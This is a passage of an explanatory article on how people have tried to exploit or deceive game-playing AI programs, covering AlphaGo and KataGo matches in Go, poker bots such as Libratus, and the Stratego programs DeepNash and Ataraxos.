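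The wrong estimate was probably the more basic problem, because DeepMind had seen similar errors before the match. Silver recalled that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed a "delusion", the team's term for a gap in its knowledge of the position that lasted for tens of moves. Searching a few moves deeper would not correct an error that lasts so long. Silver had used that rate to predict that AlphaGo would win the match 4–1.

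According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead in AlphaGo's position after Lee's move 78. AI Sensei sells reviews made with KataGo, but anyone can run the program and check the claim. If it is right, Lee's move did not win by force, and AlphaGo's estimate that it was ahead was accurate until it chose the wrong reply.

### How AlphaGo played once it was behind

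AlphaGo's moves became strange after its estimated chance of winning fell. The physicist Mile Gu, quoted by 9to5Google, said this was because AlphaGo maximised only its probability of winning. When every reasonable move had a low probability, the program played moves that would turn the game around unless Lee answered at exactly the right point.

This happens because the search averages over many continuations, including ones in which the opponent replies badly. A move with only one good answer can therefore score slightly better than a solid move that loses slowly against almost any reply. Against a professional who finds that answer at once, the move just wastes a turn or loses points.

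AlphaGo won the fifth game, though for most of it the developers were convinced that the program's evaluation of the position was wrong again. They realised only in the last few moves that its prediction of a win had been correct. If the developers could not tell a wrong evaluation from a sound one, an opponent would have had even less chance of doing so during play.

Lee's win is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo had serious gaps in its knowledge, but it does not show that people had a reliable way to exploit them. Silver thought more self-play would correct these errors, and the next version won 60 games in a row against strong players. KataGo's trouble with rings shows that an even stronger program trained entirely by self-play can still have such a gap.

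### The terms of Shin's match

Shin's match marked the tenth anniversary of Lee's. Shin played Black and started with two stones on the board, and KataGo moved first. Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026) values this head start at 18.5 points. The broadcast's win-probability software therefore gave Shin a 99% chance of winning before he had played a move. That estimate assumes near-perfect play by both sides, so it greatly overstated his chances.

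Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four graphics cards, and Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that the organisers stopped it from calculating during Shin's turns. Korea JoongAng Daily says it could consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If "variations" means visits, KataGo was searching far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

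Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo in series* that Shin chose the handicap because he thought people could not beat the program on even terms and three stones would make him the favourite. Before the offer, he had never lost to a similar program when given three stones or beaten one when given two.

It is unclear how much Shin improved in practice. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* quotes him before the match as saying that he won more practice games once he began to prepare seriously. But in an interview on 28 July, a week after the match, he told Seoul Shinmun that he had never won with two stones while preparing, even against a weaker set-up with less time per move.

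Shin planned to protect his head start. *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 "2승 이상 거두고 싶다"* (Ryu, 2026) reports that he put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60–70% or more if he reached the endgame with some of his lead left. He also hoped to take advantage of KataGo playing only "blue spots", the moves that analysis software marks as best. Top professionals have memorised many of these moves, so they can predict much of KataGo's opening play.

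### A lost lead and two wins

KataGo upset this plan with its second move in the first game, on 17 July. It approached Shin's stone in the upper right corner from three spaces away, which professionals hardly ever do. Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용* reports that Hong Min-pyo, the coach of the Korean national team, said he had never seen the move before. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point but made his month of preparation useless.

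Here the unfamiliar move hurt the human, who could not rely on memory and had to work out each reply. Shin still led into the middle of the game, but he made a mistake at move 90. Around move 102 he tried to cut off a large group of White stones in the centre, but the attack failed and KataGo took the lead for the first time. KataGo then captured five stones in the lower right corner. Shin resigned after 245 moves, about 29 points behind.

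In the second game, two days later, Shin used his memory to reduce the area of the board in which KataGo could outplay him. He and KataGo played 53 moves in the lower right, which settled about a quarter of the board within five minutes. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin chose a complicated variation on purpose, although Korea JoongAng Daily says KataGo started the sequence. Yangcheng Evening News identifies it as the flying dagger, the opening that early versions of KataGo misplayed. None of the reports suggests that KataGo misplayed it this time.

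Shin then abandoned his plan to avoid fighting. When a battle began in the centre, he cut a large White group in two instead of connecting his stones safely. He said afterwards that he had held back many times before and would not have made the cut if he had been short of time. KataGo's counterattack reduced his estimated chance of winning to 89%, but he kept the lead and won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

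In his interview of 28 July, Shin said he had been seven or eight points ahead at one stage of that game without knowing it, and had played an aggressive move in case he needed it. He would have played more safely if he had known the score. KataGo estimates the score on every move, so close positions are harder for a human to manage than for the program.

Shin kept to his plan in the third game, on 21 July. KataGo began differently, and Shin spent more than two minutes on his first move before deciding against an opening he had practised. He built a large area from the upper side to the centre and mostly avoided fighting. He knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple, according to commentator Park Jung-sang, quoted by Segye Ilbo. Shin won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

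Shin accepted that KataGo would outplay him over the whole game and tried to limit how many points it could gain by doing so, which makes sense only for a player who starts with a large lead. This strategy doesn't rely on a short search horizon or a gap in KataGo's training.

### No sign of the ring attack

Neither press accounts of the match nor Shin's interviews mention the cyclic attack, whether as something he tried or agreed to avoid. The reported games also look nothing like it. Shin won by securing territory and counting carefully, whereas Pelrine won by surrounding and capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones.

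A week after the match, Shin said that people could not beat AI on even terms even if all of humanity made it a goal. This is probably true of ordinary play, but Pelrine had already beaten KataGo on even terms with the ring attack. No one has shown whether the attack still works against the version that Shin faced. Ke Jie claimed that people can now beat the best programs, but he didn't provide a game record.

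Professionals' respect for these programs may make such weaknesses harder to find. Yangcheng Evening News observes that when a program ignores one of its own groups that is not yet safe, its opponent tends to assume that it has an answer ready. This assumption is usually sensible, but in a ring attack KataGo ignores the ring because it has misjudged the danger, and a player who trusts the program will not try to capture it.

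### Why KataGo sets few traps

According to the Korea Times, Shin said after the match that AI's weakness seemed to be that it is "too perfect", because it does not take desperate risks when it is behind. A losing human player would often try a risky move that could win the game if the opponent answers it wrongly but otherwise makes the position worse.

A program has little reason to set a trap if it expects its opponent to play as well as it does. KataGo's search normally predicts the opponent's replies with its own network. Suppose KataGo is losing and must choose between a solid move that wins 2% of the time and a trap that wins only if the opponent misses the one correct reply. If KataGo's network would find that reply 99.5% of the time, the trap appears to win 0.5% of the time, and the program plays the solid move. But a tired human might miss the reply 10% of the time, which would make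 the trap five times as likely to win as the solid move.

To choose the trap, the program would need a model of the mistakes people make. The Leela bot that gives odds in chess comes closer to this, because its developers tuned it to choose tricky moves against people. Reports of Shin's match describe KataGo's hardware but don't specify whether its operators adjusted it for a handicap game.

Shin's remark doesn't apply to every program, since AlphaGo took desperate risks against Lee. Its traps failed because a professional could easily answer them. KataGo may behave differently because it estimates the margin in points as well as the chance of winning. Shin noticed before the match that a half-point win was enough for AlphaGo, while KataGo keeps trying to increase the margin. A program that plays for points can keep recovering them one at a time, even when it has almost no chance of winning.

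This patience is also probably not much of a weakness. KataGo erased Shin's whole lead in the first game without an obvious gamble, unless its strange second move counts as one. Shin won the other two games but gave back about 14 of his 18.5 points in the second and about 7 in the third. Setting more traps might have won KataGo one of those games, but it might also have lost it points against careful play.

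### The size of the head start

Shin's wins do not show that he is KataGo's equal. Subtracting the value of the two stones from his winning margins would leave him well behind in both games, although he and KataGo would have played differently from an even start. They also played few games, and a player who wins only 30% of games at this handicap would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time.

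Shin himself told reporters that he could not confidently claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones, and that his result did not compare with Lee's win. He also doubted that his strategy would work in an even game. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* quotes him as saying that he would have to return to his usual aggressive style, because it would be hard to win by defending. Before the match, he estimated that his chance of winning once a game turned into a fight was below 10%, even with two extra stones.

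## Bluffing against poker and Stratego programs

Poker and Stratego players hide cards or pieces from each other and routinely bluff, whereas Shin Jin-seo and KataGo could both see the whole board. In theory, no deception, however long, can exploit a program that plays an equilibrium strategy. Real programs only approximate such a strategy, so their opponents look for situations where the approximation is poor.

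### Why the right amount of bluffing is safe

Suppose two players each put 50 chips into a pot. The first player then gets either a winning hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and the second player can't tell which. The first player can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet another 100 chips. If the first player bets, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet.

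At equilibrium, the first player bets with every winning hand and bluffs with half of the worthless ones, so two-thirds of the bets are genuine. A second player who calls loses 100 chips two-thirds of the time and wins 200 (the pot and the bluffer's bet) the rest of the time. On average, calling and folding both gain nothing.

The table shows what the first player collects over 100 typical hands:

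| Second player's reply to a bet | From 50 winning hands | From 25 bluffs | From 25 checked hands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 7,500 |
| Always calls | 10,000 | −2,500 | 0 | 7,500 |

After subtracting the 5,000 chips that the first player put into the pots, the profit is 2,500, or 25 chips a hand. Any mixture of folding and calling gives the same result. The second player could fold timidly for a thousand hands and then call every bet, and the first player would still average 25 chips a hand. Deception works by changing what an opponent does, but this player bluffs at the same rate whatever the opponent has done.

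The second player also has an equilibrium strategy, which is to call half of all bets. This limits the average loss to 25 chips a hand. If the players alternate seats, a player who plays the equilibrium strategy in both can't lose on average, although bad cards can still cause losses over a short session.

### Claudico, Libratus and unusual bets

In no-limit poker, players can bet almost any amount, so the game has far too many betting sequences for a program to solve. Programs of the 2010s usually solved a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of the nearby sizes in the simplified game.

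An opponent can exploit this rounding. Suppose the program in the second seat has a strategy only for the 100-chip bet, and its opponent bets 140. The correct reply is to call about 42% of the time, which makes a 140-chip bluff break even. A program that rounds the bet down to 100 will call half the time instead. Its opponent can then stop bluffing at that size and bet 140 only with winning hands. The opponent wins an average of 170 chips with each of those hands, compared with about 158 against the correct reply.

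Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built two programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and tested each against four professionals. To reduce the effect of luck, two of the professionals received the cards that the program received against the other two. The margins below are also given in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

| | Claudico (2015) | Libratus (2017) |
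|---|---|---|
| Hands played | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Winner | Professionals | Libratus |
| Margin in chips | 732,713 | 1,766,250 |
| Margin in big blinds per 100 hands | 9.2 | 14.7 |

Claudico's developers called the first match a statistical tie because the professionals' lead was not significant at the usual 95% level. But Claudico had trouble with bet sizes that its simplified version of the game left out. It rounded these bets to sizes it could handle, so the pot size it calculated could differ from the real one, and it would then choose its next bet for the wrong pot.

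In the later betting rounds, Libratus recalculated its strategy for the rest of the hand during play using the opponent's exact bet, so it did not have to round unusual bet sizes. In the early rounds, it relied on a strategy calculated in advance. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and varied their bet sizes to look for errors in its early-round play.

Each night, Libratus's software looked for bet sizes that the professionals had often used early in a hand and that were far from any size already in its strategy. A supercomputer then calculated replies to the most important ones, about three a night, for Libratus to use in later play. A weakness the professionals found one day could therefore be gone soon afterwards, whereas Dota 2 players could repeat a winning method for four days because the agent they faced was frozen.

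In its nightly repairs, Libratus used the professionals' bets only to decide which missing parts of its own strategy to calculate next. It calculated those parts as an equilibrium and did not learn to exploit the professionals' habits. A professional could waste its computing time by making odd bets on purpose, but could not trick it into bluffing too much or too little. No version of Libratus played the match without the repairs, so it is unclear how much they added to its margin.

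### Losses that matches do not reveal

In 2017, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced a more demanding test called local best response, a simple attacker that knows a poker program's complete strategy. It uses the program's bets so far to calculate how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. It then folds, calls or makes one of a few sizes of bet, depending on which looks most profitable. To evaluate each bet, it works out how often the program would fold and assumes that nobody will bet again if the program calls.

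Several of the strongest programs from the annual computer poker competition lost more than three big blinds a hand to this attacker, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. By comparison, the professionals beat Claudico by 0.09 big blinds a hand. The programs had done well against each other because they had similar gaps and rarely made the bets that exposed them.

Local best response plans only one decision ahead and never sets a trap, yet it wins by an enormous margin. Its advantage comes from knowing the program's strategy exactly, which a human opponent does not. The test therefore shows how large the program's weaknesses were, but not how easily a person could have found them. Local best response failed to beat DeepStack, a 2017 program that recalculates its strategy during each hand instead of rounding bets. This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that DeepStack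 is hard to exploit.

Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, shows the same difference between ordinary matches and a dedicated attack. In Liar's Poker, each player holds a few hidden digits. On each turn, a player either makes a higher bid on how many times some digit appears across all hands or challenges the last bid. If everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder may bid once more, which is a good opportunity to bluff.

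For the two-player game with three digits each, *Beyond Reasoning* reports that Solly won 48% of 100 hands against elite human players and lost an average of 0.04 units a hand, with a standard error of 0.10. Against an attacker trained to play a frozen Solly, it won 44% of 1,000 hands and lost an average of 0.12 units a hand, with a standard error of 0.03. The attacker had clearly found a weakness. The human result is too uncertain to show whether people had found one, since it is also consistent with a true loss of 0.12 units a hand.

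The attacker did no better with a larger network, but the developers still describe its winnings as a lower bound. The three-player game is harder to assess because even an exact equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a player's average result. The other two players may depart from the equilibrium in ways that happen to hurt the third. In this game, Solly made a second bid in about 33% of hands, compared with about 8% for each human player. It finished slightly ahead of two elite players over 100 hands, but by little more than the standard error.

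### Bluffs that last for many moves

A Stratego bluff can last for most of a game, whereas a poker bluff ends with the hand. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the higher rank usually captures the lower. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag, which cannot move. Bombs cannot move either, and they destroy most pieces that attack them.

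Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026) describes two kinds of deception as standard parts of Stratego. In one, a player uses a hidden piece to chase an opponent's revealed Major. The hidden piece looks like a Colonel or something stronger, because a weaker piece would be risking capture. If the Major keeps running away, even a Sergeant can push it around the board. The opposite deception is to move an important piece without attracting attention.

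DeepMind's DeepNash was the first Stratego program to do well against experienced people. It learned through self-play with a method designed to steer it towards an equilibrium, and Solly's developers later adapted that method. Google DeepMind (2022) reports that DeepNash won more than 97% of its games against the best earlier programs. It also won 42 of 50 counted games on the online platform Gravon.

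The Gravon result is weaker than it looks because most strong players had left the site by then, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, where people knew what they were playing, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Pim Niemeijer.

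Niemeijer has won four world championships and has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that he played a 20-game series against Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, in July 2025. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. *Nature* published the result in its 1 October 2026 issue.

The researchers told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, and they spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare between them. They also paid him extra for each win or draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought that playing a fixed strategy its opponent could study was a large handicap for Ataraxos.

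### How Ataraxos estimates hidden pieces

Ataraxos learned from about 163 million games against itself. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses moves. During training, the developers rewarded both networks for varying their choices and gradually reduced this reward. When they reduced it too quickly, the program soon settled into predictable play, which often made it easy to exploit.

The finished program still varies its play widely. It surrounds its Flag with Bombs in about two-thirds of its starting positions, so an opponent who finds a group of Bombs cannot be sure the Flag is behind it. Players observed that it uses some common bluffs less often than people do but tries others that people consider far too risky.

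A third network, called the belief network, estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. The developers trained it on games that Ataraxos had played against itself, where they knew the true answers. Before each move, the program goes through the following steps:

1. The belief network generates possible sets of identities for the hidden pieces. It guesses one piece at a time, and each guess takes account of the earlier ones.
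2. For each move it is considering, Ataraxos plays the game forward from these possible positions, using its own move network for both sides.
3. It estimates how good the resulting positions are and averages the estimates for each move.
4. It raises the probability of moves that did well, without departing too far from what the move network originally preferred, and then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

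In the series against Niemeijer, the program ran 1,000 of these simulated continuations, each 40 moves long counting both sides. This took about 1.3 seconds a move.

The networks receive a record of how each piece has behaved, including whether it has chased or fled from pieces of a given rank, passed up a chance to attack, or protected another piece. They also receive the last 32 moves. A long pattern of behaviour can therefore affect the estimate many moves later.

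### Whether a false pattern could mislead it

The belief network assumes, in effect, that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. Suppose that before a chase begins, a hidden piece has a 20% chance of being strong. Suppose also that Ataraxos would chase in this situation with 30% of its strong pieces and 10% of its weak ones. Seeing a chase should then raise the estimate to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 43%

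But if a particular person chases just as often with weak pieces as with strong ones, the chance that the chasing piece is strong is still 20%. The program would overestimate that chance by more than a factor of two.

Repeating the bluff could make the error worse. If each new chase counted as separate evidence of the same strength, the estimate would rise to 69% after a second chase and 87% after a third. But a copy of Ataraxos that starts a bluff may often continue it, and the network can learn this from its training games. Later chases would then raise the estimate much less. Spider's Web suggests that Ataraxos may raise its estimate of a piece that behaves like a valuable one, or may infer that the person is bluffing. Ataraxos has no model of the individual opponent, so it can infer a bluff only in the limited sense of giving later chases less weight.

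A person whose bluffs differ from the program's own could mislead the estimate. Sokota and colleagues expected some trouble of this kind, so they trained the belief network with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to help it cope with positions that people reach but the program's copies do not.

The team also measured how much the program relies on these estimates. The move network alone was rated 2,095, and the full program was rated 2,218. The full program's rating fell to 2,148 when the team replaced the learned estimates with ones that assumed the opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random. Ataraxos therefore still played well when its search ignored most of the clues in its opponent's behaviour. This does not show how it would do against a skilled bluffer, because a confident but wrong estimate could harm its play more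 than a vague one.

The limit in the fourth step, a penalty for departing from the move network's output, probably matters more. When the team removed the penalty, the program's rating fell to 1,733, far below that of the move network alone. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had come to depend on peculiarities of the program's own play that other opponents did not share. The penalty limits how much a wrong belief can change the move probabilities. But the move network also learned from self-play, so an unfamiliar bluff might mislead it too.

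Niemeijer's single win in 20 games is good evidence that any such weakness is hard for even the best player to find and use. He also played 100 games of Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side and more risk and bluffing. Ataraxos played the first 50 without search, winning 26, losing 21 and drawing three. By then Niemeijer knew how the program tended to arrange its pieces, but adding search more than offset his experience, and the program won 31 of the next 50 games, lost 14 and drew five.

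People at the 2025 world championship won two of their 40 games against the full version of Ataraxos, a Stratego program. Gabriele Farina, one of its developers, told reporters that a person may panic when an opponent threatens to expose a valuable piece, while Ataraxos stays calm and does not give away its secrets (Infobae, *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia*, 2026).

Ataraxos retains no information between games, so an opponent also cannot set up a deception over several of them. A person could chase only with strong pieces for ten games and then bluff in the eleventh, but the program would play the eleventh like any other. Strong human players remember earlier games, so this trick can work on them.

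None of these tests rules out a weakness like KataGo's, which people learned to exploit only after a program trained to attack KataGo had found it. The code for Ataraxos is public, so other researchers can train an attacker against it.

### The risk of adapting to an opponent

If the second player in the betting example always folds, the first player should abandon the equilibrium and bluff with every worthless hand, winning 50 chips a hand instead of 25. Strong poker players look for such habits over hundreds of hands and adjust to them.

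But an opponent can deceive a program that adjusts. Suppose the program starts with the equilibrium strategy and watches for patterns. The second player folds to every bet for 200 hands, which costs no extra chips because folding is as good as calling against equilibrium play. The program then predicts that the second player will never call, and it begins to bluff with every worthless hand. Now the second player calls every bet. The program collects 200 chips on half of its hands and loses 100 on the other half. After paying 50 chips into each pot, it breaks even on average instead of making the 25 chips a hand that the equilibrium strategy guaranteed.

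The deceiver also takes some risk, losing an extra 25 chips on every hand where the program bluffs too much and the deceiver still folds. The trick gains chips only if the deceiver notices the change quickly and the program takes longer to change back.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a poker agent trained to make adjustments of this kind. The agent reads all the earlier hands against its current opponent. In Leduc poker, the small game Timbers and colleagues also used, it won about 1.0 big blind a hand from a set of weak opponents, twice as much as a similar agent trained only against strong versions of itself. It did about as well against weak opponents it had not met in training.

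Most of those opponents could not have deceived the agent, because Murgoci and colleagues wrote the weak strategies by hand and assumed that they would not change in response to it. They also trained the agent against earlier versions of itself, which do respond to past hands. This may give it some protection against an opponent who suddenly changes strategy.

The agent reportedly loses nothing against equilibrium opponents, but this is weak evidence that it is safe, because such opponents don't punish excess bluffing. In the betting example, the equilibrium opponent calls half the time, and a player who bluffs with every worthless hand makes 25 chips a hand against it, the same as an equilibrium player would. A proper test would freeze the agent, leaving it able to read past hands, and train an attacker that could first build up a false record and then take advantage of it.

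A program can also adapt only partly. Suppose the first player follows the equilibrium on 80% of hands, chosen at random, and bluffs with every worthless hand in the other 20%. This makes 30 chips a hand instead of 25 against someone who always folds, but 20 against someone who always calls. Adapting partly limits the program's gain if the opponent's habit is real and its loss if the habit is false.
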